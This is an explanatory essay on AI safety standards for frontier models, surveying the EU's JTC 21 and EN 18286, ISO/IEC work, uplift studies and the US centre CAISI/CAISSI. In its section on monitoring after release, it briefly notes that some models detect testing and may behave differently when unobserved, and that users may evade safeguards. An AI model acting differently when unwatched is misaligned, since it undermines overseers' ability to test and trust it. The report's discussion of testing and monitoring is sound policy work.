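# Who should write AI safety standards and build the testing and monitoring they need

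## What a safety standard needs behind it

A technical standard is a written, agreed specification of what a product, process or test must satisfy. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* gives the example of A4 paper, whose sides have the ratio √2:1 in every country that uses it. Anyone with a ruler can check whether a sheet meets that standard. Governments, companies and researchers now want standards for the safety of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Checking these models requires people who can test them and other people who keep monitoring them after they are released to the public. People disagree about who should write the standards and who should build the testing and monitoring, partly because they mean different things by "standard".

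### Standards, laws, guidelines and company policies

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which its member governments have accepted, defines a standard as a document approved by a recognised body that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or the processes behind them. The document is for common and repeated use, and compliance is not mandatory. Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), a handbook from a US trade programme, reproduces this definition. The version in the International Trade Centre's *International standards* adds that the document is established by consensus.

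Unlike a standard, a law is mandatory. The trade agreement's term for a mandatory document of this sort is "technical regulation", and a voluntary standard becomes one when a regulator refers to it in a binding text. The EU's "harmonised standards" fall between the two. Whoever follows one is presumed to have met the law, and the European Commission points out that this leaves public authorities to prove otherwise.

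A guideline is advice that developers may adopt or ignore. One example is *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST, the US government's measurement agency, which presents preliminary practices for testing language models. The distinction between guidelines and standards is not always clear, though. *Different types of standards*, from the British standards body BSI, includes both "specifications", which set absolute requirements, and "codes of practice", which recommend what competent practitioners already do and allow some flexibility. Guidelines can also lead to standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests AI models, wrote that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, but that the practices it works out with them could later inform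 formal standards.

AI companies also write their own safety policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, finds that many of them define levels of capability that would call for new protections, require security for the model's files, limit deployment, and set conditions for stopping it. These frameworks look a lot like standards, and legislators have begun to use them as a reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored those of twelve developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. But a company can adopt its framework without anyone outside agreeing to the text, and can rewrite it later.

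Much of the public debate uses the word "standard" more loosely. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage uses it to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". He notes that such an account could exist without a technical standard, since some things are too hard to state precisely, and that some existing technical standards are behind a paywall and few people read them.

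### Management, performance and test methods

Three kinds of technical standard matter for AI safety. A management standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, sets out how a company should organise itself, including who assesses risks, what records staff keep and how the company reviews its own work. A performance standard sets out what a product must or must not do, such as the accuracy a medical device must reach before doctors may rely on it. A test-method standard specifies how to measure a product, so that two laboratories testing the same one get comparable results. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* summarises an example, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which gives guidance on test processes, documentation and kinds of test for AI systems.

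AI Standards Hub puts performance and test methods in one category. *Types of standards*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, separates them. The separation is more useful for frontier models, because someone can publish a good method for measuring a dangerous ability even if no one has said how much of that ability is too much.

Management standards are the easiest of the three to apply to a poorly understood technology, because an auditor can work from documents and interviews. They also give the least assurance about the model itself. A company could pass such an audit and still release a model that guides a beginner through a dangerous experiment. Trade law favours performance standards. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains that governments should, wherever possible, base requirements on performance rather than design. Makers can then choose how to meet the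 requirement, but somebody has to be able to measure the result.

That checking is called conformity assessment, which means establishing that a product or process meets a standard. The trade guide lists testing by a laboratory, certification by an outside body, assessment of a company's quality management, accreditation of the institutions that do this work, and the supplier's own declaration. A claim that a product conforms to a standard may therefore rest on an independent examination or only on the manufacturer's word.

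### One requirement, followed from hazard to revision

A working safety standard depends on a chain that runs from a hazard to a requirement, a metric, a threshold, a test, a tester, a decision, monitoring after release, and revision. For example, the requirement might be that a model must not substantially help a novice build a dangerous pathogen.

The hazard is that an untrained person might use a model to make something that could start an epidemic. Analysts describe it through threat modelling, which means working out who might try, which steps would normally defeat them, and where a model's help could let them succeed. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that frontier developers often use far more threat modelling in designing their safety tests than other AI risk management does. Without threat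 modelling, testers measure whatever is easy to measure. They might test a model on textbook virology when the novice's difficulty is keeping cells alive.

The requirement states the hazard specifically enough that a developer can be shown to have violated it. "Substantially", "novice" and "dangerous" all need definitions, and so does "the model". A model may be harmless because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because safeguards stop it from revealing that knowledge. In the second case, the developer meets the requirement only while the safeguards hold. A thief who stole the model's weights, the files needed to run it, could remove the safeguards, which is one reason the company policies also cover the security of the weights. If the drafters don't specify whether the requirement applies to the model with or without safeguards, a developer and a critic can test different versions and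 reach different results that are both correct.

The standard then needs a metric, the quantity to measure. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, recommends that evaluators define precisely and in advance what they want to measure, then justify that their tasks capture it. Here the natural quantity is uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, for instance with an internet search. Uplift can be measured as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice can change which task shows more of it. Suppose that on a hard laboratory task 2 novices in 100 succeed with the internet and 5 in 100 with the model, while on an easier task the figures are 40 and 60. The model helps more on the hard task when uplift is measured as a ratio (2.5 times against 1.5), but far more on the easy one when it is measured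 as a difference (20 percentage points against 3).

The threshold is the value of the metric at which a result changes from acceptable to unacceptable. In the invented example, a limit of "no more than double" fails the model on the hard task and passes it on the easy one, while a limit of "no more than ten percentage points" does the reverse. Experiments cannot determine which limit is right, because the choice is about how much risk the public should bear. Companies have mostly made this choice alone, without showing their reasoning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) observes that company frameworks often do not state explicitly why they chose their thresholds or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade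 Committee, lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

Somebody then has to run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For the pathogen requirement, the most direct kind is an uplift study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised controlled trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with help from either language models or only the internet. Together the tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the technique of rebuilding a virus from its genetic code. The trial took eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory with biosafety precautions. Researchers can also study uplift without a laboratory. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people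 without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 biology novices with other scientific training and some programming worked on coding tasks. This kind of study is easier to repeat but measures the hazard less directly, since someone who picks the right answer about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

The NAAIMES guidance, the first that the network has completed, covers automated tests, in which software grades the model's answers. It does not cover uplift studies, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. So the institutes have agreed on good practice for the tests that are simplest to run at scale, but not for uplift studies, which the pathogen requirement needs most. For those, they refer readers to separate suggestions from RAND, a research organisation.

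The tester needs participants, a laboratory, ethical approval, biologists and access to the model, and it also needs to be credible. The laboratory trial had two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum. Both had a representative on the advisory board and were consulted on the design, but neither had authority over it. The researchers also registered their protocol before participants began, which makes it harder for anyone to change the question to fit the results. This seems a reasonable arrangement for research, but it is less clear that it would satisfy a hostile competitor or a regulator. If the developer is the only tester, everyone else has to take its word for the results.

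A result over the threshold must then lead to a decision to delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. This link is weak in Britain, although the country has one of the most experienced testers in the world. The Commons committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release or any action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. Brundage argues that companies also need a reason to comply. He prefers fines, but also mentions insurance premiums, government purchasing and investor demands.

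Monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about a model's use, failures and effects after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define it more narrowly in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in working use, but not of wider social and economic trends. They give several reasons why tests before release fall short. The same input can produce different outputs, real users do things that no tester thought of, and some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they are not. For the pathogen requirement, monitoring would mean looking for users who extract a protocol piece by piece, or for new ways around the safeguards. Without monitoring, the verdict from before release stands for as long as the model is in use, whatever people later learn to do with it.

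The final step is to revise the standard, which starts the process again. NAAIMES warns of tests that have become "saturated", meaning the best models all score too close to the top to tell apart, and of models that have trained on the questions. The threat changes as well. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, so a threshold based on it would already have reflected older models. If nobody is responsible for updating the standard, developers will keep passing it, but passing will mean less each year.

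### Why the writing and the testing have to proceed together

A safety standard and the laboratories that test against it are best developed together. A threshold can't be enforced if nobody can measure it. If a rule forbids "substantial" uplift and no accepted study can detect it, a developer can declare compliance and no one can show otherwise. Without an agreed threshold, a test yields a number that the company calls reassuring and a critic calls alarming, and the release goes ahead or not for other reasons. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) passes on related advice from the French member of NAAIMES that evaluators should be clear, before testing, about what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

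Writing standards and running tests each teach people how to do the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects that government institutes will learn where common rules would help by running evaluations. It says that when they agree on the steps for testing a topic and put those steps into national regulation, the result is a standard. Drafters who have never seen a test carried out are likely to ask for more precision than any test can deliver.

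A demanding rule can create a market for the tests it requires, so there is some case for governments to legislate first and let testers catch up. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models required evaluations to show that their results are valid and reproducible, a year before NAAIMES published its guidance on how to run them. But this argument is strongest for rules about the quality of testing. A numerical limit on uplift would be a guess if it were written before anybody knew how large the effect is or how much it varies between studies, and developers would be right to object on those grounds.

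### Who should do it

There are five competing views on who should do this work. One is that it should be left to standards organisations. ISO and IEC, arguing their own case, say their national members from around the world reach a consensus that regulators can adopt. Another is that government institutes such as AISI and the US centre at NIST should do it, because they can combine testing models with research into how to test them.

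*Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a body to vet frontier models before release, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. In the full version of this idea, the industry funds the body and a public regulator supervises it. However, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies now plan to start without government oversight.

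Advocates of independent auditors want organisations outside both companies and government to examine developers' claims, much as accountants examine a firm's books. Those who favour international bodies argue that national rules will leave gaps because models cross borders. The views overlap in practice. For example, the companies' planned authority would reportedly certify outside auditors.

They disagree on five questions, the first of which is whether anyone can measure safety well enough to set a standard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment.

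Getting safety standards quickly may mean giving fewer countries a say in them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a small group of like-minded countries high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive process the other way round.

The views also differ on what testing costs, who has the staff and equipment for it, and whether evaluators can see enough of a model while staying independent. Independence also concerns ties to groups other than the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Rao and colleagues still list who monitors models after release as an open question.

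## The case for standards organisations

Since 1985, according to the European Commission, EU product legislation has contained only "essential requirements", which state the result a product must achieve, and has left the technical detail to standards organisations. Four of these organisations matter most for AI. ISO and IEC work internationally, and CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, with IEC and CENELEC covering electrical and electronic technology. All four have national standards bodies as members, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain.

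The best argument for having standards organisations write AI safety standards too is that nobody has to trust a particular company, ministry or charity. National members vote on the text, the committee must consider their comments, and any organisation with an interest can ask its national body for a seat. If three AI developers or one government wrote a rule, they would have to persuade others to accept it from scratch.

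Trade rules also favour using international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers obliges governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that adopts an ISO standard is therefore less exposed to trade complaints, and a developer that sells in many countries may have to demonstrate compliance only once. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can also refer to an ISO standard or adopt it in full.

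Standards organisations can also draw on an existing industry that checks whether companies meet standards. A company that wants proof of conformity hires a laboratory or a certification body. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that these are competent, and accreditation bodies recognise each other's work through international agreements. These organisations may not know how to test a frontier model, but a new AI authority would have to build the whole system before anyone abroad accepted its certificates.

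### From proposal to publication

An ISO or IEC standard starts as a proposal for new work. The proposal goes ahead only if national members vote for it and some of them promise to provide experts. A working group of experts then writes a working draft. They contribute as individuals and argue over the text line by line.

When the group is satisfied, the text becomes a committee draft and goes to the national members for comment. The committee revises it until it reaches consensus, which ISO's rules define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition from a major interest on important points.

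The next version is the enquiry draft, which ISO calls a draft international standard. National members have about three months to vote and comment, with one vote each. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. If thirty participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against are enough to defeat the draft, even though 73% are in favour. A final draft then goes to a yes-or-no vote with the same majorities, unless the enquiry produced no technical changes, in which case ISO can publish at once.

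The European procedure is similar. A draft goes through a public enquiry, a Formal Vote of the national members and ratification. CEN and CENELEC require a qualified majority and weight votes by the size of the country, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. Every member must then adopt the result as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The procedure appeals to companies largely because one European standard replaces a set of national ones.

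Most people involved in standards work never attend the European or international meetings. Each national body runs a "mirror committee", a group of local experts that follows the work and agrees the country's comments and vote. In Germany, DIN (2026) assigns the draft on AI quality management to a group on foundational standards and conformity. Anyone who wants to join the European work applies through a national body. The national bodies also run the public enquiry, so a charity or hospital that objects to a clause sends its comment to its national body rather than to Brussels.

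### The European route

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Danish Standards runs its secretariat. Over 300 experts from 24 countries took part in its meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, and the mirror committees supplied more than 1,000 others, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). The committee's own presentation, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), lists the large number of first-time drafters among the difficulties it had to manage.

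The committee's main task comes from the Commission, which issued standardisation request M/593 in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, with a deadline of April 2025. In 2025 the Commission replaced that request with an amended one, M/613, which follows the final text of the Act and moved the deadline to August 2026. Both requests concern high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for AI in uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

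The request covers ten subjects. The table lists the main standard JTC 21 was preparing for each in late 2025. It draws on an annex to CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), where "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
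| Record keeping through logs | 12 | prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 and 72 | prEN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A separate framework |

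The Commission closely monitors the drafting of these standards but does not write any of them. Seven of its officials have registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They explain the law to the experts and warn them when a draft departs from it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. The Commission reports that they found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each was supposed to cover.

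Once CEN and CENELEC have adopted a standard, the Commission assesses it again, using a checklist agreed with them. Under the checklist, the text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should apply to the product rather than to the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This last criterion fits awkwardly with quality management, which is mostly about how a company runs itself, although the AI Act specifically requires quality management.

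If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only at that point and lasts while the reference remains in the Journal. It covers only the legal requirements listed in an annex that matches articles of the Act to clauses of the standard. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards turn out to be inadequate, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications".

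The quality management standard was the first to complete the process. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025 and that the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its entry into force on 14 October, after citation in the Official Journal. The other standards have progressed more slowly, and CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to speed them up.

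### What a clause requires

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the published standard "changes everything". The enquiry draft, which may differ from the final text in details, reads more modestly. It sets out what a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, must decide, do and write down.

Under the clause on design, for example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must state the software's intended purpose and consider how people could foreseeably misuse it. It must then turn the applicable legal requirements into features that its engineers can build and somebody can check. These must be complete, unambiguous and consistent with one another, so a promise that the software will be "fair" would not be enough.

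Clause 8.4 covers testing. The company must write test plans and procedures that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result. The tests must follow good practice and be reproducible, so the company must record the conditions in which it ran them. It must also keep written evidence of the results and of anything it did in response. Before the system goes on sale, the company must also complete validation, which checks whether the requirements were adequate for the intended purpose.

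Suppose the company decides its software may reject qualified women at most two percentage points more often than qualified men. An auditor can confirm that the company set this limit, that another tester could repeat the measurement, and that the software passed. But clause 8.4 gives the auditor no grounds to object that two points is too many. JTC 21's separate standards on risk management and bias may narrow the company's choice, but the quality management standard leaves the metric and threshold to the provider and requires the provider to document them.

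It is still useful to make a company write down a limit before it can pass its own test. The company will find it harder to move the limit afterwards, and a regulator who arrives after an accident will find a record of who decided what. The draft also requires the company to give top managers defined responsibilities, control its suppliers, review changes to the system and monitor it after sale. According to the annex that matches the draft to the Act, clause 8.4 covers the Act's requirements for quality control and for testing before, during and after development.

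A provider may use other standards or its own technical solution instead of the standard, but it must then justify its measures and show evidence that they meet each essential requirement. Large companies have the resources to do this, but the presumption of conformity is likely to be worth more to small ones because it spares them that work.

### What ISO and IEC have published

The international counterpart of JTC 21 is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on AI management systems. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, sets objectives, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects problems. In 2025 SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. Without it, certifiers could issue similar-looking certificates even if their auditors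 differed widely in their knowledge of AI.

A 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI and found that it meets the standard, within the scope written on the certificate. That scope can cover one division or product line and leave out the rest. As with any management standard, the certificate contains no test result for a model. For the pathogen requirement, an auditor could confirm that the company assesses the risk of misuse, has named someone to decide on releases, and keeps minutes of the decision. But 42001 sets no level of uplift at which the company would fail, so two developers with very different tolerance for that risk could both hold valid certificates.

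The Commission examined whether 42001 could serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act and decided against it, citing "foundational differences" over the idea of risk and the purpose of the management system. In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty, typically on the organisation's own objectives. In the European draft, it means the likelihood and severity of harm to people's health, property, the environment and fundamental rights. ISO's definition covers a lawsuit or a wrongly rejected job applicant if it matters to the company, while the European draft covers the applicant regardless. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, adapting several clauses from 42001.

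Experience with the AI Act weakens the trade argument somewhat. European Commission policy is to prefer international standards, but the first one that mattered for the Act was not good enough, so a company that sells worldwide may now want to satisfy both that standard and the European one. The extra work is limited because an annex to the European draft shows which parts correspond, and companies can run one system that meets both.

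SC 42's work on testing is closer to what frontier models need. Its ISO/IEC 42119 series includes an overview of testing AI systems and a part on verification and validation, both close to publication in November 2025, according to ETUC. Two further parts were in development then, one on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and one on assessing the quality of generative systems that take text and return text. These are technical specifications, which ISO uses when a field is too unsettled for a full standard.

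### Who fills the seats

The most common complaint about this process is that big companies run it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, made this complaint in 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group said that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

In its answer, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. If so, "dominated" is too strong a word for the membership list. But the Commission admits that it holds no official statistics, and that the committee's working platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs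 them. The questionnaire's results are on the same platform, which is restricted. "Independents" could also include consultants who work for AI companies, which is why the campaign group wanted consultants to name their clients.

The people who turn up month after month with text ready to discuss do the drafting, so a headcount of members would not show who has influence. An engineer whose employer pays for the time can do this more easily than a campaigner who covers AI, toys and household appliances. A company with staff in several countries can also join several mirror committees and so help shape several national votes. I expect influence to be more lopsided than membership, though nobody has published figures showing by how much.

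Defenders reply that companies should help write the standards because they know how the systems work and have to apply the standards, and because a rule that engineers cannot follow protects nobody. The campaign group wanted JTC 21 to adopt the conflict-of-interest rules that bind the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that these rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That seems right, but the objection applies to only one of the group's demands, since experts could declare their employers and clients without anyone having to leave.

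Money is the harder problem. European law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, and the EU pays them to take part in standardisation. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, while Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million. The total of about €4.2 million covers all European standardisation, of which AI is a small part. The Commission concedes that the length of the process, the cost of attending and a shortage of skills still limit these organisations' participation.

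Even so, some of them have real positions in the committee. Small Business Standards chairs the working group that wrote the quality management standard and is writing the one on risk management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists ANEC as a contributor to EN 18286 from the beginning. ECOS, however, seems mostly to follow the work from a distance. Other groups also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children online, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. StandICT, an EU programme, has also paid more than 900 European experts a total of over €7 million to work on digital standards.

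### Value judgements in private bodies

JTC 21 often makes moral decisions, which a committee standardising a plug rarely has to do. For example, the quality management draft defines the severity of a fundamental rights violation by how many people it affects, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether the victims are children. Each of these criteria is defensible, but a court or parliament would normally have to explain in public why it chose them and how it weighed them against each other.

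In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the draft, a provider *should consider* consulting affected people about fundamental rights, and the steps for such a consultation are in a non-binding annex. The same clause gives an example in which it is "essential" to consult workers about a system that recruits or manages them. The working group decides whether that consultation is optional when it chooses between "should" and "shall", and outsiders cannot read its debate.

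Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that have legal effects. The group concluded that the drafting should meet the openness requirements that apply to law, and it wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public.

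The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and disclose harmonised standards once they form part of EU law, but it would not disclose drafts and minutes. It argued that these have no legal effect, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that disclosing them earlier would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The two organisations' rules prohibit sharing working documents outside the process, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what.

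Anyone can read a draft and comment on it at the enquiry stage. The Greek national body put all of prEN 18286 on its website, while DIN charges at least €149.80 for a copy. By that stage the working group has made most of its compromises, and a newcomer sees the outcome without the alternatives that the experts rejected.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She considered that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review before approval was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get these bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so.

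The decision favours the Commission more than the standards organisations. Anjinho was judging whether the Commission supervises CEN and CENELEC properly, because her remit covers EU institutions and they are private bodies. Her approval rests largely on the Commission's power to refuse a bad standard. A country that adopts ISO standards without such a review lacks that public check on privately drafted standards.

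### High-risk uses and frontier models

For frontier models, the most serious objection is limited coverage. The ten subjects of the Commission's request concern high-risk systems. General-purpose models, the kind that could help a novice with a pathogen, come under a separate chapter of the AI Act, and their developers can show compliance through a code of practice that does not carry the presumption of conformity.

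Almost every step in prEN 18286 starts from the system's intended purpose. For software that ranks applicants, a tester can use that purpose to decide what to measure. But a frontier model has no single purpose, and the hazards that worry people most arise from uses its developer never intended. The draft's reference to "reasonably foreseeable misuse" could cover some of them, but a tester would first need threat modelling to identify which misuse, by whom, and with what help.

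International work has the same gap, but it is narrower. In November 2025, SC 42's work list included red teaming, incident reporting and the risks of generative AI, but the committee was only about to start adding terms for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to its basic vocabulary. JTC 21 has had little room for new work because in September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed proposals outside the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were finished.

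Supporters can answer that JTC 21 wrote about high-risk systems because the Commission asked for nothing more. The AI Act also provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and lets developers rely on the code of practice until such a standard exists. A second request from the Commission could lead to a standard for frontier models that goes through the same stages, votes and review.

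I find this argument convincing for procedure but less so for content. A committee can agree on how to write up an uplift study, who should review it and what a company must do with the result. But setting a sound limit requires measurements, and the people who have run such tests work mostly for AI companies, research groups and government institutes. A mirror committee would have to recruit them before it could vote sensibly on the draft.

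## The case for government institutes

Britain's AISI and the US centre at NIST already employ some of the few people who have tested frontier models for dangerous abilities. Supporters of government institutes want to build on these teams and base standards on what they learn.

The best argument for government institutes is that a state can compel developers to cooperate. If a developer turns away a private auditor, the auditor can refuse to issue a certificate and complain. A legislature can give a public tester the right to demand access to the model, and give someone the power to stop its release. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit in Washington, and more than a dozen other groups asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what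 the companies allow (ARI 2026).

Governments also know things that private testers don't. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, and US law treats weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Most private evaluators therefore can't lawfully hold the information they would need to check the answer. Intelligence agencies have a similar advantage with cyberattacks, since they see what hostile states are attempting. The US centre draws on such knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. According to NIST, the taskforce included participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

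Public testers do not sell models or depend on clients for business. The American ones are also part of NIST, which has supplied laboratories with calibrations and reference materials for more than a century and is used to reporting the uncertainty of its measurements. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the quantity the pathogen requirement depends on.

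No single agency has all of these advantages, though. Intelligence services hold classified information, measurement scientists publish their methods, and senior officials decide whether to restrict a model. Recent American experience mostly shows how hard it is to connect these groups.

### The US centre under three names

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Under its new priorities, the centre was to be industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research, according to SSTI,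 a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. In May 2026 NIST also removed the word "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists the group's new subjects as measurement, innovation and adoption.

The centre's next change of name came from a wider change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

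Very little changed apart from the name. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It has also kept working with private partners. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks a model poses in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre.

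Two other tasks on the list are hard to reconcile with the idea of a disinterested tester. CAISI must represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and it must work with NIST staff to secure American dominance of international standards. Its staff have no stake in whether OpenAI outsells Google, but the centre has an official interest in the success of the American industry as a whole, and a foreign regulator would be right to keep that in mind when reading its results.

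### What developers hand over

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on 5 May 2026.

Under the agreements, government evaluators test models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can compare these with the finished product to see how much a model's harmlessness depends on its safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the testing can be done in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including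 some of models that were still unreleased.

If a model does badly, the centre can tell the developer and the rest of the government. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release or require a fix. A developer that disagreed with the centre about a dangerous result could still launch the model.

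Other parts of the government have stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security to make Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's two strongest models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre had little to do with either decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The outcome then depended on a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

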